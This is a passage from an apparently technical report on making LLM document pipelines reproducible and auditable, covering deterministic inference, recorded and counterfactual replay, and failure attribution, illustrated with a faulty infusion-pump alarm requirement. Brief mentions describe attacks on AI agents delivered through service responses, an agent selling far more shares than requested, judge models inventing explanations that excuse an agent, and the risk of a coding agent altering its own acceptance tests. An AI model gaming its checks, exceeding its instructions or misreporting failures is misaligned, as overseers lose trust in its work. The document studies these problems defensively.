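Controls on the plan don't change the model's arithmetic. The most direct way to make that arithmetic repeatable is to use a *batch-invariant* kernel, which adds numbers in the same order however many requests share the batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, as summarized in lecture slides from UNC Charlotte, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 were identical. In one test described in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the job took 42 seconds with these kernels instead of 26.

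The open-source serving software vLLM now has a batch invariance setting. According to its documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, the setting works on a range of NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors. A company should still test it with its own model. In *Batch-invariance*, a student report on the first version, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) found that none of the small models they tried was batch invariant. With a version from 2026, Suzuki got identical output from two models but couldn't run a third in this mode.

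Gond and colleagues, who developed a competing method, found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24 to 36% fewer tokens per second than its normal mode. Deterministic mode applies to every request on the server. When one of eleven requests needed repeatable output, all eleven had to use the slower kernels, and total speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

### Higher precision

Calculating with more digits makes rounding less likely to change which of two nearly tied tokens a model picks. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature 0 on twelve setups that combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. In BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied across the setups with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, and the length of its answers varied by roughly 9,000 tokens. In FP32, which keeps more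 digits, neither varied at all. Models that don't write out long reasoning varied much less, probably in part because their answers are shorter, so an early change affects fewer later tokens.

FP32 doesn't guarantee identical output. The same model's accuracy on a set of coding problems still varied slightly, and FP32 takes twice the memory of BF16. The researchers' tool, LayerCast, uses less memory than full FP32 by storing the model in 16 bits and converting to 32 only for the calculations. Higher precision may be most useful when a company expects to change its hardware, because batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee the same result on a different GPU.

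### Decode, verify and roll back

LLM-42, a method from Gond and colleagues, lets the server generate text quickly with its ordinary kernels. It then checks the text with the same model, but always processes a fixed number of tokens. In most kernels, the order of addition depends on the size of the input, so a fixed size gives a fixed order.

Suppose the server checks four tokens at a time and has already confirmed the word "within". The process then runs as follows:

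1. The fast path writes three more tokens: "30", "seconds", "of".
2. The verifier takes all four tokens and computes, in a single pass, which token should follow each of them. After "within" it gets "30", after "30" it gets "seconds", and after "seconds" it gets "after".
3. The first two tokens match, so the server keeps them. It discards "of" and takes the verifier's "after" instead.
4. The server replaces its stored intermediate results with the verifier's, so that no trace of the fast path affects later tokens. It then continues from "within 30 seconds after".

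If every token matches, the server keeps them all, plus one new token from the verifier. Each check therefore adds at least one confirmed token, and the process can't get stuck. The user sees only confirmed text. (The verifier confirms that another run would also write "30". It knows nothing about whether 30 is the right limit.)

Longer windows reduce the computation needed for checking but waste more work after a mismatch. With 32 tokens the server had to recompute about 7% of its output, and with 256 tokens about 46%. LLM-42 therefore checks short windows from several requests together. In tests with one 8-billion-parameter model, it recomputed 11% of tokens on the worst workload and under 3% on most. Users can request repeatable output for a single request, so a manufacturer could turn it on for its design documents without slowing other users down. In the case with eleven requests, LLM-42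 reached 911 tokens per second, compared with 415 for SGLang's deterministic mode.

### Fourteen commercial deployments

Few manufacturers that rent a model can apply any of these remedies, so they need to know how much its output varies. Suzuki measured this in October 2026 with seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each accessed through two routes. The 70 prompts combined public FDA documents on blood glucose meters with a requirement from FDA guidance, and were 12,000 to 500,000 characters long. Suzuki sent each prompt to each model through both routes, five times a day on two consecutive days, with temperature and seed set to 0 where possible. The models had to return a label, a short comment and quotations from the documents.

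None of the fourteen deployments gave identical results in every run. Twelve changed the label of at least one prompt, ten of them within the first day and two only between the days. The table shows how many of the 70 prompts had any difference among the five runs of the first day.

| Model | Provider's own interface: label / cited passages / full output | Cloud platform: label / cited passages / full output |
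|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 / 0 / 14 | 0 / 0 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 / 3 / 52 | 1 / 3 / 61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 / 11 / 31 | 0 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 / 23 / 70 | 10 / 28 / 70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 / 42 / 70 | 14 / 42 / 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 / 11 / 70 | 10 / 15 / 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 / 20 / 70 | 18 / 25 / 70 |

The cited passages varied more than the labels. Through Anthropic's interface, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 prompts but cited different passages on 23. Changes in the cited passages may be the more serious problem for an audit, because a company could confirm that its labels are stable and still find, on rerunning an assessment, that the new version relies on a different test report from the one the engineer read.

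Claude Haiku 4.5 was much more consistent across repeated runs through Amazon's platform than through Anthropic's own interface, with the same version and settings. The difference in cited passages is too large to plausibly be chance, though the difference in labels might be. A validation record that names only the model leaves out the platform, which a later reader needs to know.

Reducing reasoning and shortening prompts did little to make repeated runs identical. Suzuki repeated the test at the lowest reasoning setting on the eight deployments that allowed less reasoning, and label changes became more common in seven of them. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's interface, the number of prompts with label changes rose from 14 to 42. With much shorter prompts, containing only six retrieved passages, nine of the fourteen deployments still changed their full output on nearly every prompt.

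### What zero changes out of 70 can show

Four deployments changed no labels on the first day, and it would be easy to read those zeros as proof of stability. Suppose that a deployment would change its label on a share $p$ of all such prompts. The chance that a randomly chosen prompt shows no change is $1-p$, and the chance that 70 in a row show none is $(1-p)^{70}$. Setting this to 5% gives the usual upper limit:

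$$(1-p)^{70} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/70} \approx 0.042$$

A deployment that changes 4.2% of its labels would therefore pass this test one time in twenty. For a company with 2,000 requirements, 4.2% is 84 requirements. To lower the limit to 1%, the company would have to see no changes in 299 prompts.

The real limit is probably somewhat higher, because the 70 prompts came from only 49 combinations of device and requirement and so weren't fully independent. Five runs per prompt is also a small sample. If each run had a 45% chance of departing from the usual answer, all five would still agree about one time in twenty. Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs agreed within each day but changed between days, which shows how easily five matching runs can miss variation.

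### Repeating a whole pipeline

Suzuki also ran an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on a single GPU and had eight programs send it the 70 prompts at the same time. With batch invariance on, all 350 outputs matched, and they also matched the outputs from runs with one request at a time. With it off, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label on 5. Nothing else changed between the two conditions, so this is the study's strongest evidence about causes. Turning batch invariance on lengthened the job by 18%, from 55.9 to 65.9 minutes. That is well below the slowdowns in SGLang, perhaps because these prompts were very long and the answers short.

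The second experiment covered a complete pipeline, from the PDF files to the finished assessment. The pipeline extracted the text of 337 FDA documents, using a model to read the scanned pages, and split it into passages. For each of 776 combinations of device and requirement, it retrieved six passages, had Gemma write an assessment and checked every quotation against its source. It stored a hash of each stage's result. Suzuki then repeated the whole process under conditions that shouldn't affect the results: on another day, with the documents in reverse order, with up to 16 items at once, after killing it halfway and restarting it, and on a second machine with the same type of GPU. All 776 assessments and every intermediate result were identical to the last byte. Four runs on a smaller set of infusion pump documents also matched one another.

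The result depended on keeping the configuration fixed. On a different NVIDIA GPU, the H100, 34 of the 776 labels changed. The stored hashes showed where the differences began: some scanned pages came out differently, every embedding changed, and 126 assessments received different passages. A second H100 machine reproduced the first one's results exactly, so the differences came from the GPU type, not the individual machine. When the limit on how much prompt text the server processes at once was set lower, running eight items together changed more than 100 outputs, even with batch invariance on. The run manifest should therefore record the exact GPU model and the server's scheduling settings.

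Even a careful manifest is useful only for a limited time, because a company may have to produce its records years after the GPU that ran the model has gone out of use. Suzuki recommends archiving the model, the drivers and the software environment and, whenever new hardware arrives, listing which assessments change.

The study's only author works for the company that sells the pipeline and has applied for a patent on it, and nobody outside the company has repeated the results yet. The full pipeline used one language model and, apart from the H100 runs, one type of GPU. The study also didn't measure whether any assessment was correct. Of the 776 assessments in the reference run, 356 were "Cannot determine", and nobody knows how many of those were wrong.

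### Whether identical output is worth having

Suzuki found no rule that requires identical outputs, apart from a draft EU annex on AI in medicines manufacturing. Mandl and colleagues think identical outputs are the wrong requirement. They would let outputs vary and compare only the properties that later steps depend on. For example, two pump requirements with different wording would count as equivalent if they specified the same event and the same 30-second limit. Either could enter the design file only if it passed an exit check fixed in advance.

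This is sensible, and it may be the only option with a hosted model. But it depends on choosing the right properties. If the list includes the limit but not the revision it came from, a draft based on revision 3 will pass. The proposal has also not yet been tested experimentally.

Identical reruns are most useful for finding out what a change affected. Suppose the manufacturer removes revision 3 from its index and reruns every requirement. With a deterministic pipeline, any requirement that comes out differently was affected by the removal, and the engineers can review the list. In Suzuki's tests, two runs of GPT-6 Luna through Microsoft's platform gave different labels about 14% of the time with nothing changed. With that much variation, the list would include many requirements that the removal hadn't affected. Without a deterministic pipeline, an investigator who removes one passage to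 see whether the alarm limit depended on it would also have to run the step many times with the passage and many times without it, then compare how often "90 seconds" appears.

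## Replaying a recorded run and re-checking its acceptance

If the trace contains everything the model returned, an engineer can repeat the rest of the run without calling the model again. In this *recorded replay*, the software runs the surrounding code as before and supplies it with the stored responses, so the model's sampling, rounding and batching can't change the result.

### How recorded replay works

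*The Log is the Agent* describes a system called ActiveGraph, which relies on *event sourcing*. In this technique, a program appends every change to a log as an *event*, without overwriting any data, and calculates the current state from the log, as a bank can calculate a balance from a list of deposits and withdrawals. ActiveGraph's events include each model request, each response and each object the program creates. Every event can include a reference to the event that caused it, so a reader could trace the pump requirement back to a model response and then to the search.

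Replaying the drafting step of the pump run would work like this:

1. The program runs its own code again and builds the request to the model.
2. The software puts the request into a standard form, which removes irrelevant differences such as the order of fields, and computes a hash of it.
3. It looks for that hash among the stored requests. If it finds a match, it returns the stored response and makes no call.
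4. The program continues with this response and uses it to build the next request.

Tool calls follow the same procedure, using a hash of the tool's name and arguments. The replayed search would return the passage from revision 3 even if someone had since deleted that revision from the index.

The hash matches only if the program builds exactly the same request. A prompt that includes the current time would never match. ActiveGraph therefore forbids code from reading the clock or generating random values directly. It must take times from the log and identifiers from a repeatable generator, and it can reach outside data only through the system's own model and tool functions. Nothing enforces these rules when someone writes the code, but a strict replay compares each new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference.

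ActiveGraph's hash covers the messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. The paper's list doesn't mention temperature. If a system leaves temperature out of its hash, an engineer who changes the temperature and replays the run will get the old response with no warning.

A hash also can't distinguish identical requests. If an engineer submitted one prompt three times and got three drafts, the record has to keep their order too. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) numbers the calls instead. The third call to the model gets the third stored response, and the replay stops if a call has no response with its number. This check doesn't detect calls that swap places if the number of calls stays the same.

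### When the program asks a new question

If the engineer edits the prompt template and replays the pump run, the new request has a new hash, and the log contains no response to it. ActiveGraph stops in strict mode, but in permissive mode it calls the live model and stores the response as part of a new run. *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends a fixed rule for such cases, because an agent may send requests that no stored list of responses covers.

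During an audit, the replay should stop rather than continue live, because continuing could combine search results from March with a draft written in October. Continuing live can be useful during development. ActiveGraph can *fork* a run by copying the log up to a chosen event and continuing from there. If an engineer changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, the earlier steps need no new model calls.

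Recorded replay therefore can't show whether a better prompt would have produced "30 seconds", but it can test changes to the code that handles the draft. Suppose the manufacturer adds a rule to step 3 that compares the limit with the specification in force. The replay runs the new rule on the stored passages and draft, and the rule should reject the draft. Chawla and Koul call this *cut-point replay*, because some calls come from the record while others run live with new code.

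They tried it on six small incidents. In one, an agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when the request was for about $1,000. In all six cases, the cut-point test failed the faulty code and passed the corrected code. A test that took every response from the record, including the faulty tool's, failed both versions because the corrected tool never ran.

Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools to see which the tests would catch. Cut-point tests caught 51, and tests that took everything from the record caught none. Of the 192 changes, 110 made no difference on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. Similarly, a recording of the pump run would test the new rule on only one requirement. The incidents also used simulated models, and the researchers wrote the incidents, corrections and tests together, so the results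 demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how many faults it would catch in practice.

### What NovaFabric's replay modes guarantee

Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, presents an open-source recorder for agent runs and tests it. The recorder has several replay modes. A technical report from October 2026 by Seyedkazemi Ardebili, also titled *NovaFabric*, describes a newer version with these five:

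| Mode | What the software does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | Displays the stored run and executes nothing | Doesn't test whether the code would behave the same way again |
| Semantic | Scores stored responses by the similarity of their text | Doesn't compare meaning, so "30 seconds" and "90 seconds" may score as close |
| Exact | Reports whether the run has a fixed software environment and a seed for every call | Runs nothing, so it can't confirm that a repeat would match |
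| Mocked | Runs the program again with stored model responses and many stored tool results | Doesn't show what the model would write today |
| Intervention | Runs the program again with a changed model response | A changed tool result appears in the new record but never reaches the program |

The last limit could mislead an engineer investigating the pump. If the engineer treated the search as a tool call and replaced revision 3 with revision 4 in its result, the new record would show revision 4 next to an unchanged draft of "90 seconds". The engineer might conclude that the passage had no influence on the draft, even though the program never received the replacement.

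The mode names have also changed meaning. In the version tested in September, "exact" ran the program again with the same model, and "semantic" ran it with a possibly different model and had another model judge the answers. In the October version, neither mode runs anything. A validation file that records "passed exact replay" should therefore include the software version.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili's September test replayed ten recorded workloads in mocked mode. None made a live model call, but only two finished within the 300-second limit. That version stored tool results but didn't use them in the replay, so the programs called the real tools and got stuck waiting for outside systems. The replay reports did not show this problem because the field meant to count tool results served from the record repeated the number of tool calls in the original run. Every report therefore included substitutions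 that had never happened.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili has since corrected the field, and the newer version can serve many stored tool results. He hasn't repeated the test with it. By default, mocked replay now ends with an error if a call has no stored response or a stored response remains unused. Some capture settings keep only a hash of a tool's result, which can be used to check a copy of the result but can't be returned to a program in its place.

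### Tools that change something

A replay that calls real tools can hang, and it can also repeat their actions. If the pump pipeline also filed the approved requirement in the design file and emailed the test laboratory, the replay would file a second copy and send a second email. Returning the stored result ("filed as REQ-118") instead of calling the tools again avoids both.

NovaFabric's October version sorts the tools it can't serve from the record into those that only read, those that write, those with outside effects and those with unknown effects. It runs one of these tools only if the operator has permitted its class. The software reports network connections during a replay but doesn't block them, so a manufacturer should run replays on a machine that can't reach the design file.

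Sometimes the engineer needs the tool to run, for instance to test a fix. Chawla and Koul recommend a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the environment where deleting a file does no harm. *AgentRewind* (2026) records the state of the working folder before and after every call. To return to an earlier point, it restores the folder, sends the recorded messages to the model again, and runs everything after that live. This works for files but can't recall an email, and no method of replay undoes what a tool did during the original run.

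### What each kind of replay proves

A *live rerun* calls the model and the tools again. If it produces "90 seconds", the pipeline can still make the same mistake. If it produces "30 seconds", the engineer can't tell whether the index, the model or chance caused the difference. Either result shows how the pipeline behaves today and is weak evidence about what happened in March.

Replaying a recorded run checks whether the trace accounts for the text in the design file. It does if the stored responses and the stored code produce exactly that text. If somebody edited a number in the file outside the pipeline, the two texts won't match. *The Log is the Agent* calls a successful strict replay proof that a run is reproducible, but this only means that the run can be reproduced from its log.

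A *counterfactual replay* changes one recorded item and lets the run continue. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from an agent's search results, reuses the log up to that point and attributes any later difference to the deletion. That conclusion is safe only if the agent would have repeated the original run without the deletion, which a live model may not do.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, add a control, which they call a placebo. Their software restores the exact state before the chosen step and checks that every earlier result matches the record. It then replaces the agent's action with another one and lets the same agent continue $k$ times. It also repeats the original action and continues another $k$ times. If $n_{\text{new}}$ continuations pass the final check after the new action and $n_{\text{old}}$ pass after the original one, the effect is the difference between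 the two success rates:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{n_{\text{new}} - n_{\text{old}}}{k}$$

Canale and Soulis used $k=5$.

Their data show why the control is necessary. They began with 78 failed runs, chosen because the agent had also failed most fresh attempts at the same task. They still had to discard 16 because the agent succeeded in more than one of five restarts with nothing changed. Without the control, an investigator could have credited those successes to the change being tested.

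For the pump, an engineer could count how many drafts give the limit as 90 seconds with and without the revision 3 passage in the prompt. Suppose 19 of 20 do with the passage and 2 of 20 do without it (both figures are invented). The difference of 85 percentage points would be strong evidence that the passage influenced the number. The two drafts that give 90 seconds without the passage suggest that the model occasionally writes that limit for some other reason.

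Changing one step of a run can repair the outcome even when a different step caused the fault. For example, correcting the number during human review would also produce "30 seconds", although the fault came from the search.

### How closely two runs agree

Anyone comparing a rerun with the original must also decide what counts as the same behavior. *Replayable Financial Agents* analyzes 2,957 recorded runs on invented financial cases. Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 data errors three times each. It made the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, used the same set of tools in 56%, and called them in the same order in 26%. On another task, GPT-OSS 20B repeated its sequence of tools more often (92% of cases) than its decision (86%).

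Those models are old, but a follow-up by the same author, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), found a similar gap in newer ones. It measured how many repeats matched the most common result. For GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, decisions matched 95% and 94% of the time, while full tool paths, including arguments and results, matched 52% and 45% of the time. In one case, Sonnet 5 called the same tools in the same order and reached the same decision in all three runs, but one run used a slightly different search term and found no history, while the other two found a record of 50 earlier cases.

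The number of repeats strongly affects such figures. *Replayable Financial Agents* gives the example of a system that returns one label 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The chance that $k$ independent runs all agree is

$$0.9^k + 0.1^k$$

This is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight, so a claim that all runs agreed means little without the number of runs.

Agreement between repeated runs can also come from the recording software. In the older experiments, if the program couldn't find a valid decision in the model's text, it filled in a default label, and the logs don't show where this happened. In a separate test, Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or all tool calls from 48 stored records. Agreement stayed perfect because the same calls were missing every time. A check for required tool names caught the deletions in half the records. Comparing each record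 with a second one, made by the program that dispatched the calls, caught them in all 48.

A run's record can be complete and replay identically, yet still contain a mistake. However many times the pump run is replayed, the draft will say "90 seconds" and the script will pass it. *ESAA-Security* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes an event-sourced system for security audits of software. The system checks an agent's output against fixed rules before admitting it to the log, then replays the log and compares hashes to verify the final state. The paper acknowledges that a weak checklist would still produce a weak audit, however well the system controlled the process.

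### Reproducing the acceptance decision

Mandl and colleagues propose a design, the *Deterministic Envelope*, that lets the model's text vary but makes the decision to accept it reproducible. The model may work freely from one approved state, but a fixed rule decides whether its result becomes the next.

The company begins by listing the properties that later steps depend on. A *projection*, written $\pi$, reduces a result $y$ to those properties. Two results are *process-equivalent* if their projections are the same:

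$$y \equiv y' \iff \pi(y) = \pi(y')$$

Suppose two runs for the pump produce these requirements:

- "If the infusion line becomes blocked, the pump shall sound an alarm within 30 seconds."
- "The pump shall alert the user audibly no later than 30 s after a blockage of the line."

If the manufacturer cares about the event, the response, the time limit and the source, both reduce to the same list:

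$$\pi(y) = \pi(y') = (\text{blockage},\ \text{audible alarm},\ 30\ \text{s},\ \text{revision 4})$$

The *exit check* $G$ then decides whether a result can enter the design file. It compares these properties with conditions $C$ that the company fixed before the run, starting from the approved input state $s^-$:

$$G(s^-, \pi(y)) = \text{accept} \iff \pi(y) \text{ satisfies } C$$

For the pump, the conditions might be that the source is the revision in force, that the limit is no longer than the one in that revision, and that an engineer approves. Both requirements pass the automated conditions. A third draft with a limit of 25 seconds would also pass them, although it isn't equivalent to the other two. Mandl and colleagues allow this, but the manufacturer might not, because a 25-second limit needs a different test. In that case, the manufacturer could make a limit of exactly 30 seconds a condition.

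The original draft, which gives the 90 seconds from revision 3, would fail if the check compared it with the value in the company's register of approved documents. If the check took the comparison value from the search results instead, both numbers would be 90, so the draft would pass.

For each accepted run, the company keeps a *run artifact*:

$$R = (s^-, \tau, g, s^+)$$

The record of a run contains the approved input, the path $\tau$ that the run took, the results $g$ of the checks and the newly approved state $s^+$. Mandl and colleagues also store the conditions, the prompt, the model version and the settings. An auditor can take the stored requirement, extract the four properties again, apply the stored conditions and compare the outcome with the recorded one. Nobody can recompute the engineer's approval, so the auditor can only read the record of it.

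This works best if ordinary code can extract the properties. The model could fill in separate fields for the event, the limit and the unit, and the pipeline could then assemble the sentence from them. If a second model has to judge the sentence, the exit check may itself vary between runs. Mandl and colleagues leave open when such a check would be reliable enough.

They also insist that the model must not be able to change the conditions used to judge its work. In their example, a coding agent adds a check of international bank account numbers to payment software, and one of the seven conditions is that the acceptance tests remain unchanged.

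The method suits results that are easier to check than to produce. A time limit is easy to check, but a hazard analysis is much harder, because no short list of properties can show that it includes every hazard. The exit check for a hazard analysis depends mostly on the engineer's judgment, so reproducing the automated part reveals little about why the company accepted the document.

### When the list omits a property

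However, nobody knows in advance every property that will matter. Another draft for the pump might read, "The pump shall sound an audible alarm within 30 seconds of detecting a blockage." Its event, response, limit and source match those of the other two drafts, so a simple extraction program could treat all three as equivalent. But if the pump needs 60 seconds to detect a blockage, the alarm could sound 90 seconds after the blockage occurs and still meet this requirement.

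Mandl and colleagues describe the same weakness in their banking example. If neither the requirement nor the tests mention lowercase account numbers, one accepted program may allow them while another rejects them. They respond by refining the requirement and adding a condition for later runs. They admit that the method can't recover a property the company left out, and that they have no general way to derive the list from requirements.

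The objection seriously weakens the claim that equivalent results are interchangeable, but it does less damage to the record if the company keeps the full text. Once someone notices the problem, the company can add "when the clock starts" to the list and apply the new projection to every stored requirement without calling the model. A company that kept only the four properties and a hash couldn't do this. Either way, the correction may come after engineers have built a pump to the faulty requirement.

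### The case for identical text

A company could avoid choosing properties by treating the whole text as relevant, so that $\pi(y) = y$ and only identical texts are equivalent. Suzuki defends essentially this position, arguing that stored outputs show what a system produced, but not whether the validated system still produces it or which later changes would alter it. A deterministic pipeline can show both.

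Suzuki also argues that similar results on average are not good enough. Averages are useful for questions about a whole collection of documents, but an engineer's recorded judgment relied on one particular assessment.

The pump example shows why this argument is strong. Suppose that a new prompt template changes "within 30 seconds of a blockage" to "within 30 seconds of detecting a blockage". Comparing the four properties would miss the change because nobody had thought to list when the 30 seconds start, but comparing the full texts would flag it.

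The disadvantage of checking for identity is that every difference counts equally, so someone has to read them all. Suzuki acknowledges that a difference may not be meaningful, citing the labels that changed with the type of GPU.

The two approaches work well together. A company that runs its own model can compare full texts to find everything that a change affected, then use the projection to prioritize requirements whose limits changed over those where only the punctuation did. Mandl and colleagues call deterministic inference complementary to their design. With a hosted model, the company usually has to rely on recorded replay and a good exit check. Both remain usable after the model and its hardware have gone out of use and the text can no longer be regenerated, because a script can still check a stored requirement.

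## Finding the cause of a faulty artifact

A script can show that the stored pump requirement exceeds the limit in force, but it can't show which step of the run caused the error. *Failure attribution* is the search for that step and, when several models work together, for the responsible model.

### The decisive error

The usual definition asks what would have happened if one step had gone right. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, let $Z(\tau)$ equal 1 if a run $\tau$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. They take a failed run, keep everything before step $t$, replace the action at step $t$ with a correct one and execute the rest again, which gives a new run $\tilde\tau_t$. The *decisive error* is the earliest step whose correction turns the failure into a success:

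$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tilde\tau_t) = 1\,\}$$

For the pump, success means that the requirement states the 30-second limit from revision 4. If the search in step 1 had returned revision 4, the model would probably have written 30 seconds, so the decisive error is step 1. A better script in step 3 or a more careful engineer in step 4 would also have prevented the fault, but the decisive error is defined as the earliest such step.

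The definition depends on what counts as a correction. The engineer could have avoided the fault by typing "revision 4" into the request, but few people would call leaving it out an error. The definition also covers only the steps of the run. The pump's fault goes back to whoever left revision 3 in the search index, perhaps months earlier, and that omission isn't in the trace. A live model may not succeed every time after a correction, so an investigator has to compare success rates, as Canale and Soulis do.

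### Where a fault begins and where it shows

An ordinary program often stops with an error message close to the faulty line, but agents can fail silently, as the survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. The effects of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later. The pump's fault began in the search, entered the text during drafting, got past a script and two people, and was discovered in a test laboratory five months later. The search looked normal at the time because it had returned a genuine specification on the right subject.

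Noticing a problem along the way isn't enough either. In the runs examined in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), something flagged a deviation 31% of the time, but no response removed the deviation's effects from the run.

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured where errors start in a chain of three models. A planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the task with that answer in view, and a critic reviews the result. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, so Barrak could mark the answer at every stage. A later stage *repairs* a wrong answer by making it right and *harms* a right answer by making it wrong. The *error origin* is the earliest stage whose mistake survives into the final answer:

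| Planner | Executor | Critic | What happened | Error origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Executor repaired | None |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Nobody repaired | Planner |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Executor harmed | Executor |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Executor repaired, critic harmed | Critic |

Barrak tested eight combinations of three models, all now old, on 673 questions. Most of the errors that went uncorrected began with the planner. Planner error rates ranged from 0.79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on programming questions to 40.49% for GPT-4o on exam questions. In the later stages, repair rates ranged from 1.27% to 10.01% and harm rates from 0.25% to 1.90%. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest repair rate, as executor, and the highest harm rate, as critic.

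The repair figures are hard to compare because a model can only repair the errors it receives. Claude was the only other model that worked directly after GPT-4o, the weakest planner, so it probably had more to repair. The harm rates are small, but they show that a second model added as a reviewer sometimes spoils a correct draft.

Barrak's method needs the right answer, which an investigator usually has but a pipeline doesn't have while it is drafting. For the pump, anyone can mark the search result and the draft as wrong and see that the script and the engineer changed nothing that mattered. That puts the error origin at the search.

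### Diagnosing the pump requirement

The investigator should begin by turning the complaint into a specific wrong value. "The test passes slow pumps" could mean that the test has the wrong limit, that the requirement does, or that someone ran the test incorrectly. Here both texts give 90 seconds, and revision 4 gives 30. (The prototype, at 70 seconds, is too slow as well, but that is a separate fault with its own cause.)

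Automated judges can misidentify whether a failure was the agent's fault or came from a defect in the task or its tests. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system that makes this decision for failed software tasks. Its best version, which could run the code, agreed with human annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.83 versus 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Weaker models too often attributed failures to the task and generated plausible but unfounded explanations that excused the agent.

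Next, the investigator traces the value backwards through the record. The hash of the text in the design file matches the one the manager signed, so nobody changed the text after signing. The value was already 90 in the model's response and in the draft before the engineer edited it. The number appears only once in the prompt, in the top-ranked passage, which comes from revision 3. With good records, this trace might take ten minutes, and it shows how the error probably entered the file.

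Many diagnoses end at this point, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a trace alone can't establish a cause. In a collection of attacks on AI agents, they found that 84.9% of the successful attacks had arrived through responses from online services. But 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered the attack that way, so the first figure mostly reflects how common that route was. A manufacturer could similarly misjudge the cause of faulty requirements by counting how many drew on old specifications without counting how many sound requirements did.

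The investigator therefore runs a counterfactual replay, this time putting revision 4 in place of revision 3 instead of only removing the old passage. Suppose that 19 of 20 drafts again give 90 seconds with revision 3, and none of 20 do with revision 4 (invented figures). The old passage is then very probably the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four ways of changing what a model sees, and each answers a slightly different question about the pump:

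| Change | In the pump run | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the history | Replace revision 3 with revision 4 | Would the right document have prevented the fault? |
| Change the stated source | Present the same passage as the engineer's instruction, not a search result | Does the model trust the passage because of where it came from? |
| Insert a placebo | Use a passage of equal length with no time limit | Does the number matter, or would any change to the prompt alter the draft? |
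| Plant an error | Change the limit in the passage to 47 seconds | Does the model copy whatever number it finds there? |

The last of these may take the least effort. A model might write 90 seconds by default but is unlikely to produce 47 on its own, so generating a few drafts with 47 in place of 90 would show where the number comes from.

The replay has to start from the same state as the original run, and a matching hash doesn't guarantee this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies of each state always behaved alike, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state didn't include the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving that too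 removed all the differences. The final grades were the same throughout, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem. An investigator should therefore compare the unchanged replay with the original trace, not just with another replay.

If the provider has withdrawn the original model, the experiment can only show what a different model does with revision 3. That still helps prevent the next fault, but it is weaker evidence about this one.

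Once the investigator confirms that the passage is the cause, they have to find out why revision 3 was still in the index and which other drafts received the passage. A search of the stored traces for the passage will list those drafts. Quality rules may require corrective action for both the index and the drafts.

### Systematic faults and chance faults

The repeated drafts also show whether the fault is *systematic*, recurring whenever the same conditions do, or a *chance* fault, recurring only sometimes. The distinction is not sharp, but it affects how the company should respond. If the fault is systematic, the company can remove the condition that causes it and review everything produced under that condition. A chance fault may have no condition to remove, so the company needs an exit check that catches the fault whenever it occurs.

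Neither recorded replay nor a deterministic pipeline can distinguish a recurring fault from a fluke, since both reproduce even a fluke exactly. With a deterministic pipeline, the investigator would have to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the input passages, and check whether the fault still occurs.

With live runs, the number needed depends on how rare the fault is. As with Suzuki's 70 prompts, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one is

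$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At a failure rate of 10%, 28 runs fall just short of a 95% chance and 29 are enough, since $1-0.9^{29}\approx 0.953$. Rarer faults need far more:

| Failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If an engineer reruns a faulty request five times and gets five good drafts, that is little evidence that the fault was just bad luck, because a fault with a 10% rate won't appear in five runs 59% of the time. In the pump experiment, none of the 20 drafts from revision 4 had a wrong limit, but the failure rate could still be as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level.

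The runs also have to be independent. A hosted model can change from one day to the next, so 29 runs in one afternoon may be equivalent to far fewer independent runs. It is safer to spread them over several days.

A small difference between two conditions may be due to chance. Suppose 3 of 20 drafts are wrong when a suspect passage is included and 1 of 20 when it is removed. If the passage had no effect, chance would split the four wrong drafts at least that unevenly about 60% of the time. The investigator would need many more runs before blaming the passage.

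Faults that occur by chance can still matter. If they affect 1% of generated requirements, a company that generates 2,000 should expect about 20 faulty ones.

### When more than one cause is enough

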